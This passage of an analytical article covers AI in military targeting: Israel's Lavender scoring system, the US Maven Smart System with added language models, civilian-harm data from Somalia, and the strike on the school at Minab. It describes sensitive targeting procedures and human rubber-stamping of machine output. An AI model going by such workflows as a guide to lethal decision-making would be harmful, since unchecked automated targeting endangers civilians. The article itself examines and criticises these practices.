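For junior targets, B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked only that the person was a man, usually by listening to a voice. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their armed wings, so a woman's voice meant the system had probably made a mistake. At that speed, ten officers could check all 37,000 names in about 21 hours of work each.

The check could catch one kind of error, but it could not detect the mistake that B. called the most common, because a militant's brother or son is also male. It also could not distinguish a male police officer from a fighter. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should raise doubt, and these officers had almost no other evidence to consider.

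Software called "Where's Daddy?" tracked the marked men and alerted officers when they entered their family homes. One source said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. Sources said that in the first weeks the military usually used unguided bombs and allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant; if the marked man was not a militant, everyone killed in the house was a civilian.

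The sources disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One said it stopped after a week or two, mainly to save bombs, while another said that tens of thousands of people marked by Lavender entered the tracking system a few weeks into the war. According to the sources, by April 2024 the military was no longer selecting large numbers of junior militants to bomb at home.

Some officers defended the system. B. said he trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and his concern about human judgement was reasonable in the weeks after a massacre. Another argued that the military had no time in a war to investigate every junior militant, so it had to accept some errors. But an army that lacks the time to investigate someone does not have to bomb his house, and the law still requires it to take feasible steps to verify its targets.

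#### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces reject this account. On a web page last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. The IDF says the database is not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers may attack, and that an analyst cannot identify people as targets just because they are in it. Under the military's rules, an analyst must examine each case, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander must decide whether to strike after considering the expected harm to civilians.

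The IDF told the Guardian that it did not use an artificial intelligence system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture by the head of data science at Unit 8200. He described software that learned from known militants to find others, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He also stressed that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes he was describing Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

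The lecture is good evidence that the military had a system for scoring people, but it cannot show how officers used the scores after 7 October. The evidence on their use is testimony from unnamed officers, several of whom gave similar accounts, and the military's description of its own rules, which conflicts with that testimony. Both could be partly right if commanders relaxed the rules, or stopped enforcing them, during the first weeks of the war. The military denies any such change, saying its legal practice and policy stayed the same throughout the war. No outsider has had access to Lavender or to records of which strikes relied on it.

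### How a legal definition changes the list

A scoring system rates people by how closely they resemble examples of combatants. It contains no separate definition of a combatant, so the examples act as the definition, whether or not a lawyer has reviewed them.

A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that its developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, applying it to employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and to civil defence workers, whose jobs include rescuing people from rubble. The source pointed out that this could affect many people outside the training data. If the software learns that a rescue worker's pattern of calls is typical of a Hamas operative, it will give higher scores to others with similar patterns, such as ambulance drivers or hospital staff.

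The IDF's published rules allow it to attack members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and people who directly participate in hostilities, but an ordinary civil defence worker fits neither category. If the source is right, the software was used to find a broader group of people than the military says it can lawfully attack.

Terrorism law could have the same effect. Human Rights Watch notes that Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups and detained people merely for belonging to banned groups. It warns that if developers used similarly broad definitions to train a targeting system, more civilians could become targets. No public evidence shows that Lavender's training data included members of those organisations. But developers who need thousands of examples have an incentive to use lists the government already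 has, even if officials drew them up to freeze bank accounts or make arrests.

A broader definition can also lead officers to accept a lower threshold. An officer who sees police on the list has a reason to raise the threshold if only armed fighters count as combatants, but if anyone who works for Hamas counts, those names look correct and he has a reason to lower it. Widening the definition can therefore lengthen the list through both the training examples and the threshold, even if nobody changes the algorithm.

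Accuracy tests may miss the problem, because reviewers also need a definition of an operative. Suppose reviewers examine 300 marked people and find that 225 are fighters, 45 are police officers or civil defence workers, and 30 have no connection with Hamas. The error rate is 10 per cent if they count everyone who works for Hamas as an operative, but 25 per cent if they count only fighters. Abraham's article describes the real sample in one place as a test of "affiliation with Hamas" and elsewhere treats the 10 per cent as people outside Hamas's military wing. Without knowing which definition the actual reviewers used, we cannot tell how many of the people they judged to be correctly marked were lawful targets.

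More surveillance data would help correct some of Lavender's factual errors, for example by showing that a phone had changed hands. But it would not correct the training labels, and it could make the software better at finding civil defence workers. To find this kind of mistake, a military lawyer would need to see who was in the training data, how officers chose the threshold and what the reviewers counted as a correct answer, as well as the names on the finished list.

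The same risk would arise if the United States trained a system on the people it calls affiliates of drug-trafficking groups. There is no public evidence that American forces have used a scoring system to choose which boats to attack. If they used one whose training examples included the men already killed in the strikes, it would learn to flag people like them, including labourers and fishermen who took a job on a boat.

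## What targeting software does and where it has been used

Lavender scored people, but the best-documented American system, the Maven Smart System, mainly detects objects. Its computer vision can identify a truck beside a building, but someone has to use other intelligence to determine whether the driver is a fighter.

The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in April 2017 to apply AI to drone video. Analysts then typically spent sixteen-hour days watching footage, as Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026). Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. Officials still use "Maven" for the whole programme, including the computer-vision models. The Maven Smart System is the platform that displays the models'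 output alongside much other information and lets officers act on it.

### From a camera feed to a strike

If a drone films a missile launcher parked near a road, the video enters the platform alongside satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Analysts used to collect this material from separate systems, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

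A computer-vision model searches the video for objects that resemble those in its training images. If it recognises the launcher, a yellow box appears around it on the analyst's screen, and the analyst confirms or rejects the label. This step can be very quick. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm as "Accept. Accept. Accept."

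The launcher then joins a queue in a tool called Target Workbench, where operators approve or reject targets and prioritize them. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, a Ukrainian outlet's summary of Manson's reporting, adds that operators can send orders directly to weapons systems from there. Before they do, the software lists the aircraft and other weapons within reach and ranks them by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. In the version the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed, the request also goes up the chain of command for approval.

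After the strike, staff watch the result through the same feeds and record the damage. The system can review those reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). If the launcher survived, it can go back into the queue.

Many targets come from databases compiled before a war rather than from live detections. Intelligence staff list thousands of possible targets, and planners match them with weapons, take legal advice and turn them into orders for particular units. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* explains that Maven also draws on these databases. A building that an analyst added to a database years ago can therefore appear on the same screen as a launcher that a drone found a minute ago. Old data of this kind apparently led to the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on the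 first day of the war.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, warns that militaries are chaining together several kinds of algorithm, each with its own flaws. In the institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, she says the errors of one system feed into the next. If three steps in a row are each right 90 per cent of the time and nobody corrects the mistakes, all three will be right in only about 73 per cent of cases. Staff who check each step can raise that figure, but only if they have information that the software lacked.

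Computer vision is most useful for targeting when the object it labels is itself military. A correctly labelled missile launcher is very probably a lawful target in a war, but a pickup truck, even correctly labelled, might belong to a fighter or a civilian. The software is therefore less useful against a group whose members use the same vehicles as their neighbours.

### What language models add

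Palantir began adding Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, in late 2024. Officers can now question the system in ordinary English, have it summarise intelligence reports and ask it for possible courses of action. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that language models can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time.

In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that the language models speed up decisions made after targets are found, and do not use computer vision to find them. Accounts differ on how close the models come to choosing targets. Defense One describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that coordinates other software and does not directly recommend targets. Klare reports that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations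 or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. Both accounts could be true if Claude passes the request to another program that does the ranking, though which program produced the list makes little difference to an officer working through it.

Anthropic has since fallen out with the Pentagon over how its models may be used, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to supply theirs on classified networks.

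The strongest claim for language models comes from an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and ran much of Maven. The official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets American forces could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. GZERO Media (2026) reports the same numbers, but as targets the system could process. This is more plausible because software cannot supply the aircraft and bombs needed to hit 5,000 targets a day.

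### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The most widely repeated measure of Maven's speed comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It reports that a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched one of more than 2,000. The larger cell handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and was reputed to be the most efficient in American military history. The smaller one belonged to the 18th Airborne Corps, which tested Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

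Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The team does not say how anyone measured the two cells' performance, or how many mistakes either made. Scarlet Dragon ranged from basic simulations to live fire at practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell was looking for real enemies who were trying to hide. The comparison also seems to leave out the people at the 21 or more companies that helped develop the software.

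Later accounts have repeated the comparison without adding a new measurement. CSET cites Probasco's study again in a paper on military logistics, and CSIS calls the result the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then led the NGA, went further and said the small team had outperformed the older cell. Software plausibly removes much of the clerical work, since analysts used to spend so much time collecting data. But the exercises did not establish whether 20 people can judge targets as carefully as 2,000.

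Army leaders also hoped that firing units could make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. Whitworth said in 2025 that the system had reached this rate. It amounts to one decision every 3.6 seconds, or 72 seconds per decision for each person if 20 people shared the work equally.

Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* treats a remark by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, as apparent confirmation. But Cooper said only that AI could cut processes that took hours or days to seconds, and he didn't give a number of decisions. He also said that humans would always decide what to shoot.

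### The air war against Iran

The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS says Maven helped and that this was ten times what was possible before the platform existed. Manson has separately confirmed that Central Command was using Maven, but she says in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the number "doesn't have to be because of AI". Forces with a prepared target list and enough aircraft and missiles in place can hit many targets on the first day of a war, with or without new software.

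The White House said that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. The average of about 340 a day was far below the 5,000 that the NGA official described, so the software's capacity probably did not limit the campaign. The White House said that all the targets were legitimate, but journalists found destroyed civilian buildings.

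Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had "enabled" these strikes and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Later in the same statement, he said that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. The two claims presumably describe different parts of the process. A search of the data may take seconds while the coordination of a strike still takes hours, so the shorter figure should not be read as the time from finding a target to bombing it. (Hvylya reports that a single cell can now do that within minutes.)

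Usage figures show that staff relied heavily on the platform. A Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) that classified use rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next. Peak daily use of language models rose about 45-fold, to some 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that such models process and produce. But staff can use tokens for summaries and routine paperwork as well as for targeting, and the Pentagon declined to give examples from the war. Hudson, in an opinion piece, puts the number of strikes at 13,500 and says Maven supported almost all of them. "Supported" could mean that the software found the target, or only that an officer looked at it on a Maven map.

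The Human Rights Activists News Agency, an American group, recorded more than 1,700 civilian deaths in the war. Nobody can tell from that total whether Maven made the strikes more or less dangerous to civilians, because there is no comparable set of strikes in Iran carried out without it.

### What the military records about its use of AI

AI's part in a particular death is hard to trace, as an earlier campaign shows. On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven's computer vision had helped find the targets. The American military had never before said this publicly about specific strikes.

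One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq who was standing a few metres from the parked car it hit. The military accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence. When reporters asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no sign of its use in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Without a record of which strikes used Maven, even the military cannot compare them with those that did not.

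### Somalia before and after Maven

An Airwars study works around this gap by comparing the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when, according to Manson, Maven arrived in Somalia. The study, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), published with The Intercept, counted alleged American strikes and civilian casualties in each period.

The counts come from Airwars' database of American military action in Somalia since 2007. Its researchers collect official statements, local and international news, photographs, videos, social media posts and military documents released to journalists, as The Intercept (2020) described when the database opened. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, a page last archived in 2025, puts civilian deaths since 2007 at between 91 and 167, while the military had acknowledged five. The Airwars range includes only incidents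 that the military has confirmed or whose reporting Airwars grades as at least fair.

The table gives the main results as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Deaths per strike are calculated from the first two rows.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
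| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

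The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153). This rise is uncertain because, with numbers this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide roughly a quarter of the time. The data do contradict any claim that Maven brought an obvious fall in civilian harm. Shabibi reaches a similar conclusion, that there is no evidence AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

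#### The rules had changed first

President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia nine months before Maven arrived. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths even without the software. Shabibi acknowledges them and says the Pentagon's secrecy makes it almost impossible to isolate the effect of AI.

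The "before" period also includes about nine months under the looser rules, so the two periods do not separate the old rules from the new ones. Maven did not come into full use as soon as it arrived. According to Kraus, special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. Some strikes in the "after" period therefore probably did not involve Maven, and no public record shows which ones did.

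Strike numbers since then also seem to have followed the president's policy more closely than the software's capabilities. The United States carried out 48 strikes in Somalia during President Biden's term, when Maven was far more capable than in 2017. By July 2026, it had carried out at least 207 in Trump's second term, according to Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026). US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026), so repeating the study for these years would depend even more on local reports.

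Airwars' method has its own uncertainties. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* notes that other countries also bomb targets in Somalia, so broad criteria for including incidents may attribute some of their strikes to the United States. Narrow criteria would miss covert American strikes. Misattribution would distort the comparison only if the share of wrongly attributed strikes changed between the two periods, which may have happened as the battlefield became more crowded.

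Software may still have contributed to the rise. Maven was meant to find more targets and shorten the time needed to attack them, so one would expect more strikes if it worked. Commanders with looser rules could also make more use of a tool that found more targets. *Maven's dawn* (2026), Airwars' own version of Shabibi's article, reports that Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration with military units, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

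#### The strike at Barisha

Shabibi also describes an attack in which Maven's role is clearer. One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old farm labourer named Barakat was riding home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press.

Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicle carrying Barakat, blowing off his right arm and killing his two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR but never released the results.

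If this account is right, the computer vision correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and the mistake was treating the men inside as a threat. Without the software, the Americans might not have noticed them. A more accurate detector would also have found the vehicle, and the commander would have held fire only if it had shown him something about the men that changed his mind.

### Whether better detection spares civilians

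Supporters of military AI argue that it could save civilians by detecting things people miss. During one early raid, a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. An algorithm could detect a child near a target in the same way. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a member of the Maven team wrote that the victims would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed AI for drone cameras. That is possible if the software would have detected people the operators had overlooked, but identifying the car would not have helped, because the operators had already recognized it.

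*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) reviewed thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to identify how each mistake happened and which kinds of mistake AI might prevent. In one incident, a pilot matched a threat report to the wrong location and attacked civilians and friendly troops. Software that compared the aim point with the original report could have warned the pilot. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a similar proposal to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person.

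An article in Lawfare argues that the military already has what it needs to use AI responsibly and that the real fault is in how it selects targets. Stanley hopes people and machines will catch each other's mistakes. These proposals are reasonable ways to correct errors of fact. They would also require commanders to use the software to look for reasons not to strike, whereas the figures officials publish are about how many targets it helps them hit.

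Measurements of accuracy are scarce and inconsistent:

- A week after combat trials began, the first algorithm reportedly identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.
- Manson's later reporting was much less favourable. Kraus's review says that more than half of the early detections in Somalia were wrong, and the book puts the first models' accuracy in unfamiliar terrain below 30 per cent and sometimes below 10.
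- In later tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, while analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps managed 84 per cent.

These figures may not measure the same thing. One test might count how many of the boxes the software draws around objects are right, and another how many of the objects in view it finds. A model that marks only the clearest objects could do well on the first test and badly on the second, and the second matters more for civilians near a target. The models have also improved since these tests. None of the figures compares civilian deaths with and without the software, which is what the argument is about.

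An increase in the number of strikes could outweigh even a real reduction in civilian deaths per strike. In Somalia, strikes increased 2.4-fold, so the military would have had to cut civilian deaths per strike by about 58 per cent to keep total civilian deaths at their earlier level. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but there is no published evidence of a reduction anywhere near that large.

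### The boat strikes

Maven is well suited to the campaign against alleged drug boats because analysts have to find small vessels in a very large area of sea. *Why won't the Pentagon say if it's using AI*, an investigation by the newsletter The After-Action Report, sets out most of the public evidence on whether analysts used Maven in the campaign.

Southern Command has Maven. A Palantir product sheet lists the command among Maven's users and describes a component that searches hundreds of kilometres of imagery for objects. A contractor has advertised for a Maven specialist at the command's headquarters in Florida, and the command asked Congress for an extra $3 million for Maven in 2027.

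Southern Command has also used Maven to find smugglers. Stanley, its former science and technology adviser, told Manson that the command had used Maven to identify a drug-running vessel, which a crew then boarded. An NGA official told her that Maven had helped to detect, classify and stop more than three dozen suspicious vessels. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, confirms that Maven has detected drug boats in the Caribbean. These accounts show that Maven can help find smuggling vessels, but they don't connect it to any of the boats the military has destroyed since September 2025.

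When asked about the strikes, a Southern Command spokesperson said the tools used in targeting were secret for operational security. This refusal is weak evidence about whether the strikes used targeting software. The Pentagon has openly promoted Maven's role in Iran, so its silence about these strikes is noticeable, but military commands often refuse to discuss their methods.

General Francis Donovan, who leads Southern Command, came closest to an answer in March 2026, when Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked him to commit to not using AI in a decision to use lethal force. He described a targeting process from the night before: "There were only humans involved. The data was helping us make decisions." This could be a denial that anyone used AI at any stage that night, or it could mean only that people made the decision, even if software found the boat or sorted the data. Neither reading covers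 other nights. At the same hearing, he said his forces "fully maximize" autonomous systems and cooperation between people and machines, but he did not tie this to the strikes.

The only specific denial is second-hand: a source familiar with the operations told the newsletter that Special Operations Command was adamant it had not used Maven in the strikes. The denial deserves some weight because that command oversees the unit that carried out the first attack. But it may not cover what Southern Command's own analysts did, and it does not rule out the use of other AI tools.

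Jesselyn Radack, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, considers the circumstantial case strong. She points to the difficulty of tracking small boats across open water and to the speed and steady pace of the attacks. The first point has some force because the software can help with this kind of search, but the Coast Guard had been finding and stopping such boats for decades before Maven existed. The pace is weak evidence, since the military destroyed at least 81 vessels in fifteen months, or about one every five or six days, whereas in Iran it struck hundreds of targets a day.

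Maven could therefore plausibly have helped to find some of the boats, but there is no public proof that it did, and no evidence that any software recommended killing a crew. Computer vision could give a boat's position and course, which would be just as useful to a boarding party, but it could not establish that the men on board were affiliates of a designated terrorist organization. For that, officials would have had to rely on other intelligence and their own definition of an affiliate.

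## How a target is checked before it is struck

American forces are supposed to put a target through the same checks whether an analyst or a program such as Maven proposed it. These checks are part of the joint targeting cycle, a six-phase process that the armed services share. Air Force Times (2026) lists the phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, the mission itself and an assessment afterwards. Most of the checks come before the commander's decision.

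| Check | Question | Who usually does it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target development | What is this place, object or person, and how does the enemy use it? | Intelligence analysts at the regional command and national agencies | A database entry and a target folder |
| Vetting | Is the intelligence accurate? | The command's intelligence staff, with other agencies | Reviewers' findings in the folder |
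| Validation | Is a strike lawful, within the rules of engagement and useful to the mission? | Targeting staff and military lawyers | A place on the list of valid targets |
| No-strike and restricted lists | Does the law protect the target, or do special limits apply? | Intelligence and targeting staff | An entry on one of the lists |
| Collateral damage estimate | How much harm would the strike do to civilians? | Analysts trained in the method | An estimate for a particular target and weapon |
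| Positive identification | Is this really the target, and is it military? | The crew or the staff directing the strike | Mission logs and video |
| Approval | Should the strike go ahead? | A commander with authority over that kind of target | An order |

### From a database entry to a strike

The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of places that American forces might attack. Each has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current, according to a Washington Post investigation that The Philadelphia Inquirer published as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

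Staff vet a target and then validate it before a strike. Suppose an analyst lists a warehouse as a missile store. In vetting, intelligence staff check whether it holds missiles, how old the photographs are and whether the coordinates match the building. In validation, targeting staff and lawyers start from that description and ask whether they may attack a missile store and whether destroying it would help the mission. If the warehouse actually holds grain and nobody noticed, the lawyers can apply the law correctly and still approve an attack on it.

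Vetting is optional under American doctrine, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. But a former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before strikes on the first day of a campaign.

Planners also compare the target with two lists. The no-strike list names places that the law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools and places of worship. The restricted list names lawful targets that forces may hit only under certain conditions, such as a power station that they may disable but not destroy. A school missing from the no-strike list is still legally protected, but planners get no warning from the list. A protected place can lose its protection if the enemy fights from it, so both lists need regular updates.

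Analysts estimate collateral damage in up to five levels. They first check whether civilians or protected buildings are within range of the weapon's effects. If so, they look for a smaller bomb, a different fuse or another angle of attack that would reduce the risk. They estimate how many civilians would die only at the fifth level, using figures for how many people are usually in that type of building at that time of day. If the estimate is high, a more senior commander makes the decision. This method does not protect against misidentifying the target, because an analyst who mistakes a school for part of a naval base has no reason to estimate how many children are in it during school hours.

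Positive identification requires "reasonable certainty" that the object of attack is a legitimate military target. A crew can usually watch a moving vehicle on video. A Tomahawk cruise missile flies to coordinates that planners have normally loaded in advance, so identifying its target depends mostly on the information in the target folder. A three-star commander usually gives final approval after a legal review, and sensitive targets can require approval from a higher level, a former senior defence official told the Post.

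The process above is for planned targets, which the military calls deliberate. Dynamic targets are those that forces come across during operations, such as a missile launcher leaving a tunnel, and staff may have only minutes to answer the same questions. They can usually see a dynamic target as they decide, but have little time to find out who is in or near it. They have had years to learn this about a deliberate target, but their information may be out of date.

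### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

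The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, in a building that had once belonged to the base. By 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrances. The New York Times (2026) found that satellite images showed a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls painted blue and pink. When the DIA's data reached Central Command, it still labelled the building as a military target, and officers there used it to set the coordinates.

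This was an error of fact. The naval base was a military target, and no American official has argued that the school was one. Hegseth did allege that Iran fires missiles from schools, but when the Post asked about this, his office only referred the newspaper back to his remarks. The checks are designed to catch this kind of mistake, and there were several chances to catch it.

#### The analyst's note

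In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders, according to The Decoder. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on staff to enter changes by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. *Defense Intelligence*, a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor, had already listed technical and operational risks to that project.

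Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Kaine (2026) also asked what formal procedure analysts have for reporting doubts about a target. Reviewers needed to look at a recent photograph, because validating the entry again could not have helped if they only confirmed that a naval facility is a lawful target.

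A former senior defence official cited in Lowell's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that specialists check a building carefully when they first list it, but that nobody may review it again until commanders consider a strike.

#### The warnings

The Pentagon's software for developing targets included alerts for staff to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, a CNN report, Cohen writes that senior commanders bypassed such warnings and approved the strikes. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that it directly contributed to the strike on the Minab school.

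The law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, as Human Rights Watch (2026) noted after the strike. If commanders had been told that the intelligence was years old and went ahead anyway, it is hard to argue that they met that duty. In their defence, an alert that appears on thousands of entries does not single out any of them, and checking them all takes time.

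Checking the targets need not take long, though. Suppose the list had 3,000 targets and an analyst needed two hours to compare each one with recent imagery. A hundred analysts could finish in 60 hours each, or about a week of long shifts. The New York Times reports that the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the regional commands. The United States had also planned for a war with Iran for decades and had a say in when this one began.

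Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used the optional vetting process. Three people familiar with vetting told the Post that older targets may not have had an updated check. Even a very good database would have needed one, because a list of 1,000 targets that is 99 per cent correct still has ten wrong entries.

Staff would normally have looked at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers who notice something odd at this stage can ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. It is not known whether anyone asked for one at Minab. The Pentagon has not said who approved the target.

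#### The civilian-harm team

The Pentagon had created another safeguard in 2022, a programme to reduce civilian harm, in response to the previous year's drone strike on civilians in Kabul. About 200 people worked on it, ProPublica reports. Before a campaign, they were supposed to map where civilians lived and moved, and to check and update the no-strike list.

Under Hegseth, the department cut the programme by about 90 per cent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, although the command later refilled a few of the posts to help with the Iran campaign. Bloomberg reported in September that no civilian-harm specialist had reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

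Opponents of the programme had argued that the law of war and the existing targeting rules already protected civilians, and that extra oversight would slow commanders down. The bombing of the school in Minab is strong evidence that the existing rules were not enough. It is weaker evidence that a full team would have saved the school, since the wrong entry had gone uncorrected while Central Command had all ten specialists. But nobody was about to bomb Minab then, and the specialists were meant to do their most detailed work once planners started preparing a campaign.

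It is also unclear whether the school was on the no-strike list. If it was, someone failed to compare that list with the targets. If it was not, the specialists who updated the list would have been well placed to add it.

### From "human error" to overreliance on AI

The New York Times reported on 11 March that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing software caused the mistake. Officials thought this unlikely and blamed a human error common in wartime. A week later, Albergotti's sources also blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because software could have compared satellite images or searched the internet, where even an Iranian business listing showed the school.

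By July, attention had shifted to the commanders who had bypassed the warnings and to the analyst's note. In September, Bloomberg published an investigation citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased internal review. The officials attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff expected it to flag the stale or inconsistent intelligence on Minab, but it did not. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target for the first day.

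Erfan's headline overstates this. The officials named reliance on AI as one cause among several, and the Pentagon itself has published no finding.

The accounts from March and September are compatible because they explain different parts of the failure. People mislabeled the building and left the error in the database for years. Failing to catch it in February was also a human error, but the software made that failure more likely, because staff who expect a program to find old records have less reason to look for them.

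CNN's account is harder to reconcile with the others. If the targeting software displayed warnings, it is odd that staff were waiting for one from Maven. Perhaps senior commanders dismissed general alerts about the age of the data, while more junior staff expected a specific alert about Minab. The warnings may also have appeared in a different system. The public evidence does not show which explanation, if either, is correct.

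American forces made a very similar mistake long before they had Maven. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's workforce was "spread thin". In the Minab strike, some staff seem to have assumed that a piece of software had verified the target.

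#### Palantir's reply and the changes to Maven

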